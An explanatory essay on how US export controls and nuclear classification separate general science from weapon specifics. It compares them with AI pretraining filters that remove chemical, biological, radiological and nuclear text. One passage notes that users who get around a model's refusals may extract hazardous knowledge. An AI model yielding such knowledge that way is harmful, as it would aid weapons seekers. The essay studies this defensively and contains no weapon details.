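# How Export Controls and Nuclear Classification Separate General Science from Technical Specifics

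## The control regimes and the filters they are compared with

United States law restricts some technical information as well as physical weapons. A production drawing for a missile part or a repair manual for a military radar can fall under federal rules even if nobody ships any hardware. These rules come from two bodies of law that developed separately. Export controls govern what may leave the country or reach a foreigner, while classification governs who may see a piece of information, even among Americans.

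Weapons rely on ordinary physics, chemistry and engineering, which universities teach and journals publish, so a rule covering everything useful to a weapons designer would cover most of science. Since the 1940s, officials in both export control and nuclear classification have therefore left general science unrestricted and withheld the details that turn it into a working weapon. The boundary is hard to define, and the agencies' attempts to define it have produced decades of definitions, lists, exemptions and disputes.

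Companies that build AI language models have recently faced a similar problem. A model learns from an enormous collection of text, some of which could help a person make a weapon, and a developer who wants to exclude that text has to specify what to exclude.

### Who controls what

The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) cover military items. Section 38 of the Arms Export Control Act lets the President control exports of "defense articles" and "defense services". The President has delegated that power to the Secretary of State, whose Directorate of Defense Trade Controls runs the system, according to the copy of the regulations in Lexaris' *Purpose and Definitions*. The State Department decides what goes on the U.S. Munitions List, with the Defense Department's agreement. Exporting a listed item requires the Directorate's prior approval unless an exemption applies. A civilian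 purpose does not by itself remove an item from the list.

The ITAR controls information and assistance as well as hardware. It calls the information technical data, which is chiefly what a person needs to design, make, operate or repair a military item. Under the definitions in the Department of State's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2022), a person who trains a foreigner to build or maintain a defense article is furnishing a defense service, even without providing any documents.

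The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover civil goods and "dual-use" goods, which have both civil and military applications. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers them, now mainly under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* includes almost every item in the United States, American-origin items anywhere in the world and certain foreign products made with American technology, so the rules can bind a foreign company that has never dealt with the U.S. government. But an item "subject to the EAR" does not always need a license. The requirement depends on whether the item is on the Commerce Control List, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. Ordinary goods not on the list still fall under the EAR, in a residual class, but most of them can be exported without a license.

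Nuclear information has its own control regime. The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018) explains that the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 gives the Department authority across the whole government over Restricted Data. This is information about nuclear weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), or the use of that material for energy, unless the Department has released it. The Department's current rule, Part 1045 of its regulations, appears as *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. The rule applies to any agency or person, including private individuals, companies and universities, that has access to Restricted Data or generates information that might turn out to be Restricted Data.

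That last category is unusual in American law. The Department presumes that new information within the definition is classified until its Director of Classification decides otherwise, which is how the "born secret" doctrine works in practice. For work done privately, without a government contract, only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can decide whether to classify it. They must do so in writing, and the Department must then announce in the Federal Register that a decision has been made. In principle, the government could therefore consider a physicist's private writing secret even if the physicist had no clearance and no federal grant.

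The Department of Energy's *Zero-Based Regulating* (May 2026) set a conditional expiry date of July 13, 2031 for Part 1045, which the Secretary can extend. The Department promised to withdraw the change if it received significant adverse comments by June 29, 2026. The Atomic Energy Act, which defines Restricted Data, would stay in force either way.

Most other government secrets, from war plans to the performance of a conventional missile, come under Executive Order 13526, which lets designated officials across the executive branch classify National Security Information. The order applies only to information that the government owns, produces, commissions or controls, so it does not cover a private researcher's independent findings. Information becomes secret only when an official decides to classify it, and under section 1.7 officials may not classify basic scientific research information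 that is not clearly related to national security.

The two classification regimes restrict access and disclosure. To read a classified document, a person normally needs a security clearance and a work-related reason, and passing it to an uncleared colleague is a violation even if both are U.S. citizens. The export regimes restrict transfers to foreign destinations or foreign persons and do not otherwise restrict Americans. A document can fall under several of these rules. For example, classified information about an item on the Munitions List is also technical data under the ITAR.

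Three other agencies have smaller roles. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses exports of reactor equipment, the Department of Energy controls exports of technology for making special nuclear material, and the Treasury Department administers sanctions against particular countries and people.

### Exports that never leave the country

Under U.S. export controls, information can be exported without leaving the country. BIS's *Export*, a section of the EAR, counts releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as an export, which lawyers call a "deemed export". The release doesn't have to be in writing. Berkeley Lab, a federal research laboratory in California, warns its staff that a demonstration, an oral briefing or a site visit can be enough. The ITAR also treats disclosing technical data to a foreign person as an export, wherever the disclosure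 takes place.

A "foreign person" is roughly anyone who is not a U.S. citizen, a permanent resident (green card holder), or a refugee or asylee with protected status. According to Boston College's *Key Definitions*, a deemed export under the EAR goes to the country of the person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency, whereas under the ITAR it goes to every country where the person has ever been a citizen or is now a permanent resident.

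The EAR and the ITAR can treat the same employee differently. Suppose an engineer grew up in Iran, later became a Canadian citizen and now works in Texas on a temporary visa. If her employer shows her technology controlled under the EAR, the law treats that as an export to Canada. If the employer shows her technical data controlled under the ITAR, it is an export to both Canada and Iran, and the State Department generally refuses licenses for countries under an American arms embargo. A colleague who is an American citizen can read the same data without a license because the ITAR does not count a transfer between people in the United States as an export when the recipient is a U.S. person (eCFR, *Activities that are not exports, reexports, retransfers, or temporary imports*).

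The deemed export rule exists because working in a laboratory is an effective way to get sensitive technical information, as the University of Nevada, Reno's *Deemed exports* notes, and a visitor who has learned how to make something can take that knowledge home. Universities care where the controls stop because a physics department with students from many countries could hardly run a seminar if every technical explanation required a license. Such seminars are possible because the controls exempt taught principles, published information and fundamental research, meaning research whose results are ordinarily published and for which the researchers have accepted no secrecy or proprietary restrictions. A 1985 presidential directive, NSDD-189, made that kind of openness general federal policy.

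### What a pretraining filter does

A language model begins as a very large set of numbers that encode no knowledge. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, the developer trains it on a huge general corpus of web pages, books, papers and computer code. At each step the model predicts the next fragment of text, and the training procedure adjusts the numbers slightly to make the right answer more likely. The model learns chemistry without being taught the subject specifically, because knowledge of chemistry improves its predictions of chemistry papers.

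Later stages of training turn the model into an assistant and teach it to refuse certain requests. The model still has the underlying knowledge, though, and a user who gets around the refusal may be able to extract it. Developers have also tried to delete particular knowledge from a finished model, a technique called unlearning. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, argue that this is difficult because current methods can leave some of the harmful content recoverable or damage the model's other abilities.

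A pretraining filter acts earlier, by removing selected text before training. Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic wanted to remove harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They used a classifier, a smaller language model trained on examples of harmful and harmless text, to score every document in the corpus for harmfulness. They discarded the documents that scored above a chosen threshold and trained new models from scratch on the rest. For comparison, they trained matching models on the same number of unfiltered examples, so that they could attribute differences in the models' knowledge to the filter.

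The policy choice is where to set the threshold. Lowering it removes more hazardous documents but also more harmless ones, while raising it keeps more of both. Engineers measure the result by recall, the share of hazardous documents the filter catches, and the false-positive rate, the share of harmless documents it wrongly removes. Recall alone is not enough to judge a filter, because one that removes every document has perfect recall.

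Short of that, a developer could drop whole subjects. A corpus with no chemistry, microbiology or nuclear physics would contain very little about making weapons, but a model trained on it would be of no use to medical students, reactor engineers, or the people who design vaccines and detectors against the same weapons. Much of the relevant science is dual-use in the same sense as the goods on the Commerce Control List. An account of how a poison acts on the body would help a poisoner, but doctors can't do without it. In the Anthropic experiments, filtering too aggressively mainly harmed ordinary chemistry and biology, the harmless subjects closest to the target. Developers therefore have a commercial reason as well as a public-spirited one to filter narrowly. Chen and colleagues found a setting that lowered the model's score on a test of hazardous knowledge with no significant loss on their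 other tests, but they say it is an open question how precisely such filtering can be aimed.

### The question the two subjects share

Export officials and nuclear classifiers have had to write rules meant to separate general principles from the specifics that give a dangerous capability, in words that exporters, reviewers and sometimes courts could apply. A filter also needs a written rule, even though a machine applies it. Some of the classifiers that Chen and colleagues tried used a language model whose instructions were a "constitution", a written description of the content to flag. This serves nearly the same purpose as a classification guide, the list of topics that a human reviewer uses to determine which specific information is secret and at what level.

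Export regimes mostly restrict who may receive information, which limits what a developer can borrow from them when designing a filter. Under these regimes, one engineer may be allowed to read a drawing that another may not, but a model trained on that drawing might describe it to anyone who asks. The developer has to decide once, for all future readers, whether to filter out a text, so filtering is more like classification than licensing.

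Published information is a bigger difficulty. Both export regimes generally stop controlling information once it has properly become public, and a pretraining corpus is largely material that is already public. A filter that copied the ITAR's exemptions word for word would therefore remove almost nothing. Of the export and nuclear rules, only the nuclear rule has developed provisions for information that is circulating and still dangerous. Under Part 1045, an unauthorized release does not automatically declassify anything.

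The review process also differs. When a member of the public requests a secret nuclear document, the Department of Energy reviews it line by line, removes the classified parts and releases the rest, and the requester can appeal. The Anthropic filter kept or dropped whole documents, and the author of a wrongly discarded chemistry paper would have no way of knowing. But a filter's mistakes do less harm than a censor's, because people can still read the discarded paper on the web or in a library, and the model may learn the same chemistry from another one.

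Three aspects of the drafting do carry over: the choice of a default, the words that separate a principle from a specification, and the provision for doubtful cases. The four regimes differ considerably on these points, as the table shows.

| Regime | What it covers | Default | Exemption for general science | Published information |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ITAR (State Department) | Technical data on listed military items | Free unless listed | Commonly taught principles; fundamental research | Free if public through a recognized channel |
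| EAR (Commerce Department) | Civil and dual-use technology | Broadly covered, but often no license needed | Fundamental research; catalog courses | Free, except some encryption and firearms files |
| Atomic Energy Act (Department of Energy) | Nuclear weapons, special nuclear material and its use for energy | Presumed secret until reviewed | Basic science presumed unclassified | Still secret after a leak |
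| Executive Order 13526 (executive branch agencies) | Government information on defense and foreign relations | Open until an official classifies it | Basic research not clearly related to national security | Still secret after a leak |

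## Judging information by how hard it is to rediscover

In 1945, the scientists of the Manhattan Project, the wartime program that built the atomic bomb, had to decide which of their results to publish. Congress had not yet passed an Atomic Energy Act, and the Army treated everything the project had produced as secret. One way to choose was to estimate how much work a competent outsider would need to find the same result. If little work was needed, secrecy would hardly delay a rival, and it would deprive other scientists of a useful result. A rule that releases information if competent people could find it themselves with a stated amount of effort is called a rediscovery test. It works only for some kinds of secrets.

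### Plans, facts and techniques

The physicist Louis Ridenour told a Senate committee in February 1946 that if he thought of a number and kept it secret, nobody else could find it out. If he kept secret the amount of uranium a bomb needed, other people could still find it out, though without his help. An invasion date is like the number he thought of. In a *Fortune* article of November 1945, Ridenour had called such information "operational", to distinguish it from "scientific" information about nature and "technical" information about the design and performance of weapons.

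The properties in the table below come from *Subjective and Objective Secrets*, a chapter of Arvin Quist's treatise on classification, which the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) hosts online.

| | Operational | Scientific | Technical |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Example | The date of an invasion | A measured property of an atomic nucleus | A weapon's design, or a process for making a part |
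| Length | Compact: a few words | Diffuse: usually a long report | Diffuse |
| Who understands it | Almost anyone | Usually only scientists | Usually only other technical people |
| Can a rival find it alone? | No, because the choice is arbitrary | Yes, by asking the right question | Yes, or the rival can find another method that does the job |
| Can it change? | Yes, almost to the last moment | No | Yes, through improvement |
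| Life as a secret | Short: the event reveals it | Long, if rediscovery takes much effort | Long, for the same reason |

Techniques fall between the other two columns. Nature doesn't determine a technique, because engineers can usually exploit the same fact in several ways, and a later team may improve on the method or replace it. But a technique has to work, so it isn't arbitrary in the way an invasion date is. An outsider with a laboratory can try methods until one works, whereas no experiment will reveal a date that a general picked. Quist compares technical secrets to trade secrets such as the formula for Coca-Cola. A competitor might arrive at that formula, or at a different one that sells just as well. American trade-secret law protects the formula but not the launch date of a new drink.

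Quist ends by grouping scientific and technical information together as "objective" secrets, because a rival can discover either. That is reasonable for a classifier estimating how long a secret will last. But the difference matters to someone trying to leave science free, because withholding a fact of nature obstructs everyone who works in that field. If only one technique is withheld, they still have the fact and can look for a technique of their own.

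Major General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, had made a similar division before a House committee in October 1945. He testified that some of the so-called secrets were established scientific facts and not secret at all. A larger class consisted of the answers to hundreds of practical problems, such as how to purify metals and handle dangerous materials. "There are other ways to do this," he said. "We hit one way." Other nations could solve the same problems if they spent the money, labor and time, so secrecy affected only their relative speed. The biggest class was the skill of American workers and managers, which he did not expect any other nation to match soon. Quist concludes from this division that secrecy can protect facts and techniques, but that keeping a rival from acquiring industrial skills and strategic materials takes other measures, such as export controls.

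Ridenour thought each kind of information needed its own policy. He recommended "security by concealment" for operational plans. For science he recommended "security by achievement", which meant letting American scientists talk freely and relying on them to stay ahead. He recommended both for weapon designs, since fast work would produce the weapon early and concealment would preserve surprise and delay countermeasures. According to Quist, the Defense Department seems to have adopted, or at least seriously considered, a version of security by achievement in 1971. That policy would have left information unclassified in technologies where a lead was indispensable and the United States already had one.

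### The Smyth Report rules

The Manhattan Project applied a rediscovery test before the war had formally ended. Groves had commissioned Henry Smyth, a Princeton physicist, to write a history of the project for the public. Officials expected that releasing some information would make the rest easier to keep secret, according to *Smyth and Tolman Committee Reports*, a short history from OSTI, the Department of Energy's information office. The War Department published Smyth's history, known as the Smyth Report, within days of the bombing of Nagasaki.

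Smyth and Richard Tolman, a Caltech scientist who advised Groves, wrote the rules for what it could contain. According to Quist, in *Declassification of Atomic-Energy Information*, an item had to satisfy at least one condition in each of three categories:

- Category I: the item was important to a reasonable understanding of the project as a whole, or it was of true scientific interest and likely to help American scientists.
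- Category II: competent scientists generally knew it already, or they could deduce or guess it from what they knew and from the fact that the project had succeeded.
- Category III: it had no real bearing on the production of atomic bombs, or a small group of competent scientists could discover it in a well-equipped college laboratory within a year. The rules set the size of the group at 15, with no more than five senior members.

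The report left out the actual construction of a bomb altogether. (In the text that Quist reproduces, an "or" stands between categories II and III. Taken literally, it would mean that an item did not need to satisfy both, but Quist reads the rules as requiring all three.)

A made-up example shows how the categories work together. Suppose the project's chemists had combined two published techniques into a more accurate way to calibrate an ordinary laboratory thermometer. Smyth could have printed the method because it satisfies all three categories. It satisfies category I because laboratories everywhere could use it, although it reveals almost nothing about the project. It satisfies category II because a competent scientist outside the project could deduce it from the published techniques. Thermometer calibration also has no real bearing on producing bombs, which is enough for category III,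 and a college group could probably have found the method within a year anyway.

If the method had instead come from a chance observation that nobody could have deduced or guessed, it would be just as useful and harmless, but it would fail category II and stay out of the report. The name of the company that supplied the thermometers would also stay out because it is of no interest to science, although publishing it would endanger nobody. Requiring a positive reason to include each item made sense for one official book, but as a general rule of secrecy, the three categories would withhold a great deal of harmless material.

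The college-laboratory condition has lasted better as an idea because it sets a numerical limit on effort, at most 15 person-years of work. It also limits the equipment, so a result that needed a factory or a large reactor would fail, however simple the idea behind it. But the condition doesn't specify what the 15 scientists know at the start, including whether anyone has told them what to look for. How much they can do in a year also depends on their tools, which now include AI.

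In *A tale of openness and secrecy*, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2012) describes an unplanned test of this kind. In the fall of 1945, five faculty members and four graduate students at the University of Pennsylvania tried to work out the technical details of the bomb. They had done wartime research on radar and had no connection with the Manhattan Project. They read the prewar literature and the Smyth Report, gave each other seminars and turned their notes into a book. One chapter contained an idea about weapon design that was still classified. The head of the Manhattan Project's declassification office accused them of seeing secret reports. They replied that a figure he found suspicious came from the *New York Times*, and that a word he found suspicious was in the dictionary.

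Groves had the passage cut anyway. His office explained that the War Department would prefer potential enemies to work the idea out for themselves. Groves evidently valued the delay enough to withhold something he knew outsiders could find. The government kept the idea classified until 1951, well after the Soviets had shown that they had mastered it.

The Pennsylvania case is less clear as evidence than the group hoped. William Parsons, a weapons expert from Los Alamos, the project's design laboratory, suspected that the group had picked up hints in conversation with his former colleagues. Nobody proved this, but the group had not worked in isolation. The Smyth Report had also given them a starting point. Its contents had passed a test of what competent scientists could deduce, but publishing them allowed those scientists to deduce more.

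### The Tolman Committee

The Smyth Report answered some of the public's questions, but scientists and industrial contractors wanted to publish their own wartime work. In November 1945 Groves asked Tolman to draft a general policy. Tolman assembled a committee of seven scientists, including J. Robert Oppenheimer and Ernest Lawrence, which delivered its first report on November 17.

Its members did not believe that concealing scientific information could contribute to national security in the long term. Quist quotes them as reasoning that if war was likely within five or ten years, there were probably good reasons to closely control much scientific information. But they thought this control would also "weaken us disastrously for the future", perhaps 20 years later. The right amount of secrecy therefore depended on how soon they expected a war, and physicists could not predict that any better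 than other people.

The Tolman Committee listed eight reasons for releasing information. Six were progress in general science, in general technology, and in the military and nonmilitary sides of both nuclear science and nuclear technology. Military progress counted in favor of release because the committee assumed, as Ridenour did, that American work would go faster in the open. The other two reasons were that people outside the project already substantially knew the information, or that they could readily obtain it "by theory or minor experimentation". The committee's reasons against release were harm to military security, to the American position in international discussions and to patents. The Smyth rules excluded any item that outsiders neither knew nor could deduce. The Tolman Committee instead made ease of rediscovery one consideration among several, and it expected their relative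 importance to change with experience, scientific progress and the international situation.

The committee also considered "information that cannot be kept secret" as a reason for release and rejected it. Quist does not record why, but the criterion the committee did adopt, "readily obtainable," suggests a reason. It covers only information that a rival could obtain with little further effort. No fact of nature can be kept secret forever, so the rejected criterion would have favored releasing all of nuclear science immediately, including results that would take a rival ten years to reproduce.

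The physicist John Manley, a reviewer under this policy, wrote in *Physics Today* in November 1950 that the committee recommended immediate release for basic science with little direct application to producing nuclear materials or weapons. The release of information that was valuable to science but also bore directly on production would depend on international events. Information of immediate military use, most of which had little to offer science, would stay secret until the threat of atomic war had really receded. For the dozen or so substances it considered sensitive, the committee put most of the chemistry, metallurgy and ordinary physics in the group for immediate release, but none of the technology. Scientists serving as reviewers then checked individual documents against lists of topics based on these decisions.

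Four senior reviewers, including Manley, took a stronger position when they met in Berkeley in August 1946. They told Groves that "the facts of nature cannot long be kept as classified information" and that trying to do so even for a year or two did not serve the national welfare. This is close to the argument that the Tolman Committee had declined to adopt, but the reviewers applied it only to facts of nature. They also argued that a short delay harmed American science more than it helped American security.

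Manley's article also describes cases that a rediscovery test handles badly. Suppose a nuclear constant was known to within 10 percent before the war, and the project then measured it to within 2 percent. An outsider could look up the rough value but would have to work to get the better one, and reviewers often argued fruitlessly about how much precision to allow. In other cases, a sensitive result lay at the end of a series of steps, none of which seemed worth classifying by itself. Reviewers generally agreed on the "central core" of secrets but disagreed about how many of the steps around it belonged in a protective "buffer area".

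### Estimating what a rival knows

A reviewer who applies a rediscovery test needs to know what others have already discovered. In another part of his treatise at FAS, Quist rates how well classifiers can know this. Experts know published work very well. Their knowledge of unpublished, unclassified work is good for the United States, middling for friendly countries and poor for unfriendly ones. Even intelligence agencies know very little about the classified work of unfriendly countries. Estimates of what others have discovered are therefore least reliable for the countries that matter most, and a classifier who relies on published literature instead will tend to underestimate what those countries know.

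Forecasts of when a rival will catch up have the same weakness. In 1945, Time's *Atomic Age* reported that James Chadwick, the chief British adviser on the bomb, thought any nation with the raw materials could make one within five years without American help. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, close to Chadwick's estimate, but Soviet spies had penetrated the Manhattan Project, so the test is poor evidence of how long independent discovery takes. According to FAS's *Security Classification of Information*, such dates are so hard to estimate that officials usually review scientific and technical secrets periodically rather than set a declassification date in advance.

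### The Nth Country Experiment

In the spring of 1964, the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, assigned two physicists with recent doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a credible nuclear weapon from unclassified literature. The laboratory wanted to find out how far newcomers could get. Analysts at the time called the prospect of more countries acquiring nuclear weapons the "Nth country problem". According to the National Security Archive (2025), a research institute that publishes declassified records, a third physicist, Robert Selden, joined in March 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966. The laboratory had planned on one year, but the designers completed their final draft report in December 1966, after about three person-years of work. The experiment ended the following spring.

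The organizers tried to prevent the kind of leak that Parsons had suspected in Pennsylvania. The physicists had to avoid all classified information, and they could use the laboratory's computers and technical support only with open information. They communicated with the supervising committee in writing, because a raised eyebrow might have revealed that they were on the right track. The experiment covered only design. According to an excerpt from the laboratory's own account, also published by the National Security Archive, the organizers excluded engineering and fabrication problems.

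Livermore considered the experiment a success. James Frank, the weapons designer who edited the report, said so when introducing briefings for government officials, and a State Department notice described the result as a "workable" design. Decades later, Dobson recalled Frank telling the designers that their weapon would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as the Hiroshima bomb.

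It is less certain that the design would have worked as the physicists expected. Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, points to a critique by two other Livermore scientists that survives only in fragments. They had better computer codes than the newcomers, got different figures, and judged the newcomers' confidence in the expected result unwarranted. Wellerstein concludes that people should not cite the experiment as proof that nuclear weapons are easy to design. He suspects the weapon would have done much less than its designers predicted, though he calls this a hunch. He wrote before the Archive published the briefing records, which show that both Frank and the designers called the experiment a success. But the government still withholds the technical basis for that verdict, so outsiders can't settle the disagreement.

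Even if the design was sound, the newcomers had advantages that many others would lack. When an official asked whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested that they could not. The National Security Archive reports that the three were in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. Unlike the scientists at wartime Los Alamos, they knew from the start that a bomb was possible, and they could read two decades of newer literature. They also noted "possible security leaks" they had come across at the laboratory and in print, so their isolation may not have been complete. They produced only a paper design, so the experiment did not test access to nuclear material, which the Archive considers the largest barrier to acquiring a weapon.

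The experiment therefore supports only the conclusion that, by the mid-1960s, the open literature could take a few very able physicists a long way toward a weapon design. Their three person-years were a fifth of the effort that the Smyth rules had allowed a college laboratory, although spread over more than one year. A classifier who looked only at person-years would have released the design, but the government kept it secret. It gave the physicists clearances at the outset because the law would treat whatever they invented as Restricted Data, and Department of Energy reviewers have since withheld even the list of open publications they consulted. The Smyth Report had also excluded bomb construction, regardless of how easily anyone could rediscover it. In both cases, officials applied a rediscovery test to the science around the weapon but did not let it decide whether to release the weapon's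 design.

### What a delay is worth

If capable outsiders can eventually work out a technique, secrecy only delays them, and some experts have concluded that the delay is too short. A task force of the Pentagon's Defense Science Board (1970), whose members included the physicist Edward Teller, guessed that tightly controlled information stays secret for perhaps five years on average, and advised against counting on more than one year for vital information. It noted that secrecy had not long delayed Britain or China in developing hydrogen weapons. Openness had helped American industry, whose lead in microwave electronics and computing grew after the government released wartime research in 1946. The task force thought the Defense Department could cut the amount of classified scientific and technical information by perhaps 90 percent.

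These were informed guesses, and the task force gave no data to support the one-year and five-year figures. Vannevar Bush, who had directed American military research during the war, took the opposite view. In a 1948 speech quoted by FAS, he said that the idea that no secret keeps for long "flies in the face of the facts". He cited years of American work on detecting submarines, which had stayed secret and proved useful in the war. According to the same chapter, the government has kept some Restricted Data classified for more than 40 years, although a rival may have learned it in the meantime.

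In an interview with D’Agostino (2021), Wellerstein gave what he considers the most charitable argument for nuclear secrecy. A lack of information may not stop a country from getting the bomb, but if it adds cost or time, diplomats have longer to act. He thinks the argument is reasonable but hard to support with evidence. In his view, written information has rarely decided whether a nuclear program succeeded. Politics, expense, treaties, allies and sabotage have mattered more, and using the instructions still takes skills and a large industrial base. He contrasts this with a computer virus, whose written code is already the finished technology. Withholding text can accomplish much more when the text is most of what a person needs.

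Wellerstein also explains why secrets tend to accumulate. Releasing one small fact usually brings a modest benefit, while the worst possible consequence is terrible, so an official can always justify waiting a few more years. Each decision is sensible, but together they produce an enormous collection of mostly unimportant secrets. A rediscovery test works against this tendency by making the official estimate how long secrecy would delay someone trying to rediscover the fact.

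The value of a delay also depends on whom it delays. Security by achievement is a strategy against a rival in a race, such as the Soviet Union, whose scientists had to match each American advance. It does nothing against a newcomer who would be satisfied with an old, crude weapon. The Defense Science Board's task force had the Soviet Union mainly in mind when it wrote that secrecy works best against "restrained friends" and "incompetents", neither of whom it considered a serious threat. After the terrorist attacks of September 11, 2001, unskilled groups looked more dangerous. Selden, looking back on the experiment, thought that terrorists could develop a nuclear weapon if they were technically savvy and had a lot of resources. A group with neither skills nor resources might give up if it were delayed by several years. Despite its doubts about secrecy, the task force wanted to keep protecting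 detailed drawings and special manufacturing techniques, which such a group would find hardest to produce for itself.

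## Choosing a default: controlled until released, or free unless listed

A rediscovery test helps an official judge a piece of information, but researchers produce results long before any official sees them. A secrecy rule therefore needs a default status for information that no one has reviewed yet.

The law controls a nuclear weapon design until an official releases it, but export controls apply to a missile coating only if an official has listed it. Suppose two Americans who don't work for the government each have one of these ideas. If one sketches the weapon design on a napkin, an example from Secrecy News' *DOE Classifies Privately Held Info* (2001), the government could in theory claim the right to seize the napkin. The other, who thinks of a coating to protect the nose of a missile, can describe it to any American and needs permission to tell a foreigner only if the coating falls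 under an entry on an export control list. If she applies for a patent, however, the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government order her to keep the idea secret.

### How nuclear information became secret by default

Congress first considered a narrower law. Senator Brien McMahon's draft of December 1945 left "basic scientific information" free and restricted only "related technical information", according to *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, a history that FAS hosts online. One witness testified that, in his experience, basic science and practical know-how ran into one another "in indescribable confusion". Early in 1946, news broke of Soviet atomic espionage in the United States and Canada, and members of Congress worried that the existing Espionage Act was too weak. Congress dropped the distinction and controlled nearly the whole subject. Eight years later it replaced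 the 1946 Act with a looser one.

| | Atomic Energy Act of 1946 | Atomic Energy Act of 1954 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weapons | Manufacture or utilization | Design, manufacture or utilization |
| Nuclear material | Production of fissionable material | Production of special nuclear material |
| Energy | Use of that material to produce power | Use of that material to produce energy |
| Test for release | Publication possible "without adversely affecting the common defense and security" | Publication possible "without undue risk to the common defense and security" |
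| Reasons to share information | Scientific progress | Scientific and industrial progress, public understanding, a larger fund of technical information |

Both definitions of Restricted Data begin with "all data concerning", so they cover a student's calculation as well as a factory blueprint. The change to "special nuclear material" was mainly meant to cover fusion fuel, such as tritium.

The new test for release made more practical difference. Almost any fact about reactors could help a rival a little, so under the 1946 wording a strict official could withhold nearly all of them. The "undue risk" test let the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency that had taken over from the Army, accept some danger for a benefit. Congress wanted American companies to build nuclear power stations, and President Eisenhower had promised to share peaceful nuclear technology with friendly countries.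 A country with reactors would be closer to having a bomb, and Congress implicitly accepted that risk in the 1954 Act. The U.S. Code still contains that test, along with a duty to review continuously what the government can release.

According to the same history, both Acts included the born-secret doctrine because a new discovery might matter so much to national security that it needed immediate control. The doctrine affected few outsiders in 1946 because nearly all American atomic research took place in government facilities and the government owned almost all the fissionable material. Conventional military technology, by contrast, came mostly from companies hoping to sell it to the government, and the government could not readily have treated their work as secret from the start.

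### What officials must weigh before classifying

Under the Department of Energy's current rule, Part 1045, new information is only provisionally secret until the Director of Classification makes an "initial determination", a term that the Department of Energy (2018) defined when it revised the rule. The Director may classify the information only if its unauthorized release could reasonably be expected to cause undue risk. The Atomic Energy Act applies that test only to declassification, but the rule also applies it to the initial determination, so information can meet the definition of Restricted Data and still remain unclassified.

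The Director must first check that nobody is using classification to hide lawbreaking, prevent embarrassment or restrain competition. The Director also consults a list of subjects that are generally secret or generally open, with basic science among the open ones. Section 1045.70 then requires the Director to evaluate seven criteria:

- whether the information is so widely known, or so apparent to knowledgeable observers, that classifying it would cast doubt on the credibility of classification;
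- whether publication would help others develop countermeasures or otherwise jeopardize American weapons;
- whether it would significantly help potential adversaries make nuclear weapons or nuclear materials, or use nuclear energy for other military purposes;
- whether it would help terrorists obtain or use a nuclear weapon or nuclear material;
- whether it would damage foreign relations;
- whether it would benefit the public, for example through education, public discussion or economic growth;
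- whether it would benefit a government program by cutting its costs or making it more acceptable to the public.

The first criterion resembles a rediscovery test but does not specify how much effort rediscovery would take. The next four can justify secrecy, and the last two favor release. The rule does not weight the criteria, so two conscientious directors could reach different answers about the same information. Information stays secret while its status is undecided, but the Director cannot classify it if the analysis leaves significant doubt about the need to do so. The Director also judges whether a doubt is significant, so how much this limit protects openness depends on the Director.

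When an agency's reviewers find no guidance covering a document, the rule gives the Director 90 days to decide whether the information is Restricted Data. Until the Director decides, the reviewers must protect the document as at least Secret, the middle of the three classification levels. The section on privately generated information sets no deadline.

These provisions survived the deregulation effort of 2026. The Department of Energy had planned for Part 1045 to expire in 2031, but Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026) reports that it withdrew the change on July 9 after receiving adverse comments. Its identical proposal was still pending that month, so the expiry date could take effect later. The Department has not amended section 1045.70 since 2018, and the eCFR text of August 6, 2026 still contains the definition of Restricted Data and the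 presumption of secrecy.

### Control by list

Export controls use the opposite default, leaving information free unless it is listed. The State Department's Munitions List covers military items in 21 categories, and information becomes technical data chiefly because it relates to a listed item. The Commerce Control List has ten categories, such as electronics, lasers and marine equipment. Each has a group of entries for technology, most of which refer to equipment, materials or software elsewhere on the list. An exporter sending a technical report abroad therefore starts by asking what item the report is about and whether either list includes that item.

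The people who draft such a list have to foresee what will be dangerous, and both departments have provisions for what they miss. The last category of the Munitions List lets the State Department control an unlisted article until it can amend the proper category. The Commerce Department can place a new technology in a temporary class while it works out a permanent entry. It also restricts unlisted goods and technology when the exporter knows that the recipient will use them for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or for certain missiles. All these provisions depend on somebody noticing the danger, and until then the information can usually move freely.

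Executive Order 13526 has no list of items. To classify government information, an authorized official must decide that it belongs to one of eight broad subjects, such as military plans or weapon systems, and be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure would cause. Besides exempting basic research, the order bars the official from classifying information when there is significant doubt, as Part 1045 does. Unlike Part 1045, it leaves information unclassified if no official has considered it, although an employee who believes that something new should be secret has to protect it while an authorized official decides, normally within 30 days.

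### Privately generated information and SILEX

The born-secret default is most controversial when the information comes from people who have never worked for the government. In March 1950, the AEC asked *Scientific American* to cut several sentences from an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe. The magazine complied and destroyed 3,000 copies it had already printed. In the 1960s, the AEC gave four companies permits for private research on enriching uranium with gas centrifuges, and later asked them to stop. The companies complied, according to *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*. The Act forbids communicating Restricted Data to unauthorized people, but not coming up with it. Even so, a person without a clearance could end up with no right to possess the record of their own original idea.

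Public interest groups objected to the government's claim over private ideas, and in 1998 the Department of Energy responded with safeguards that still apply. The Secretary or Deputy Secretary must decide on each claim in writing and cannot delegate the decision, and the department must give public notice. The notice need not give details, and it must protect the private party's interests as well as national security.

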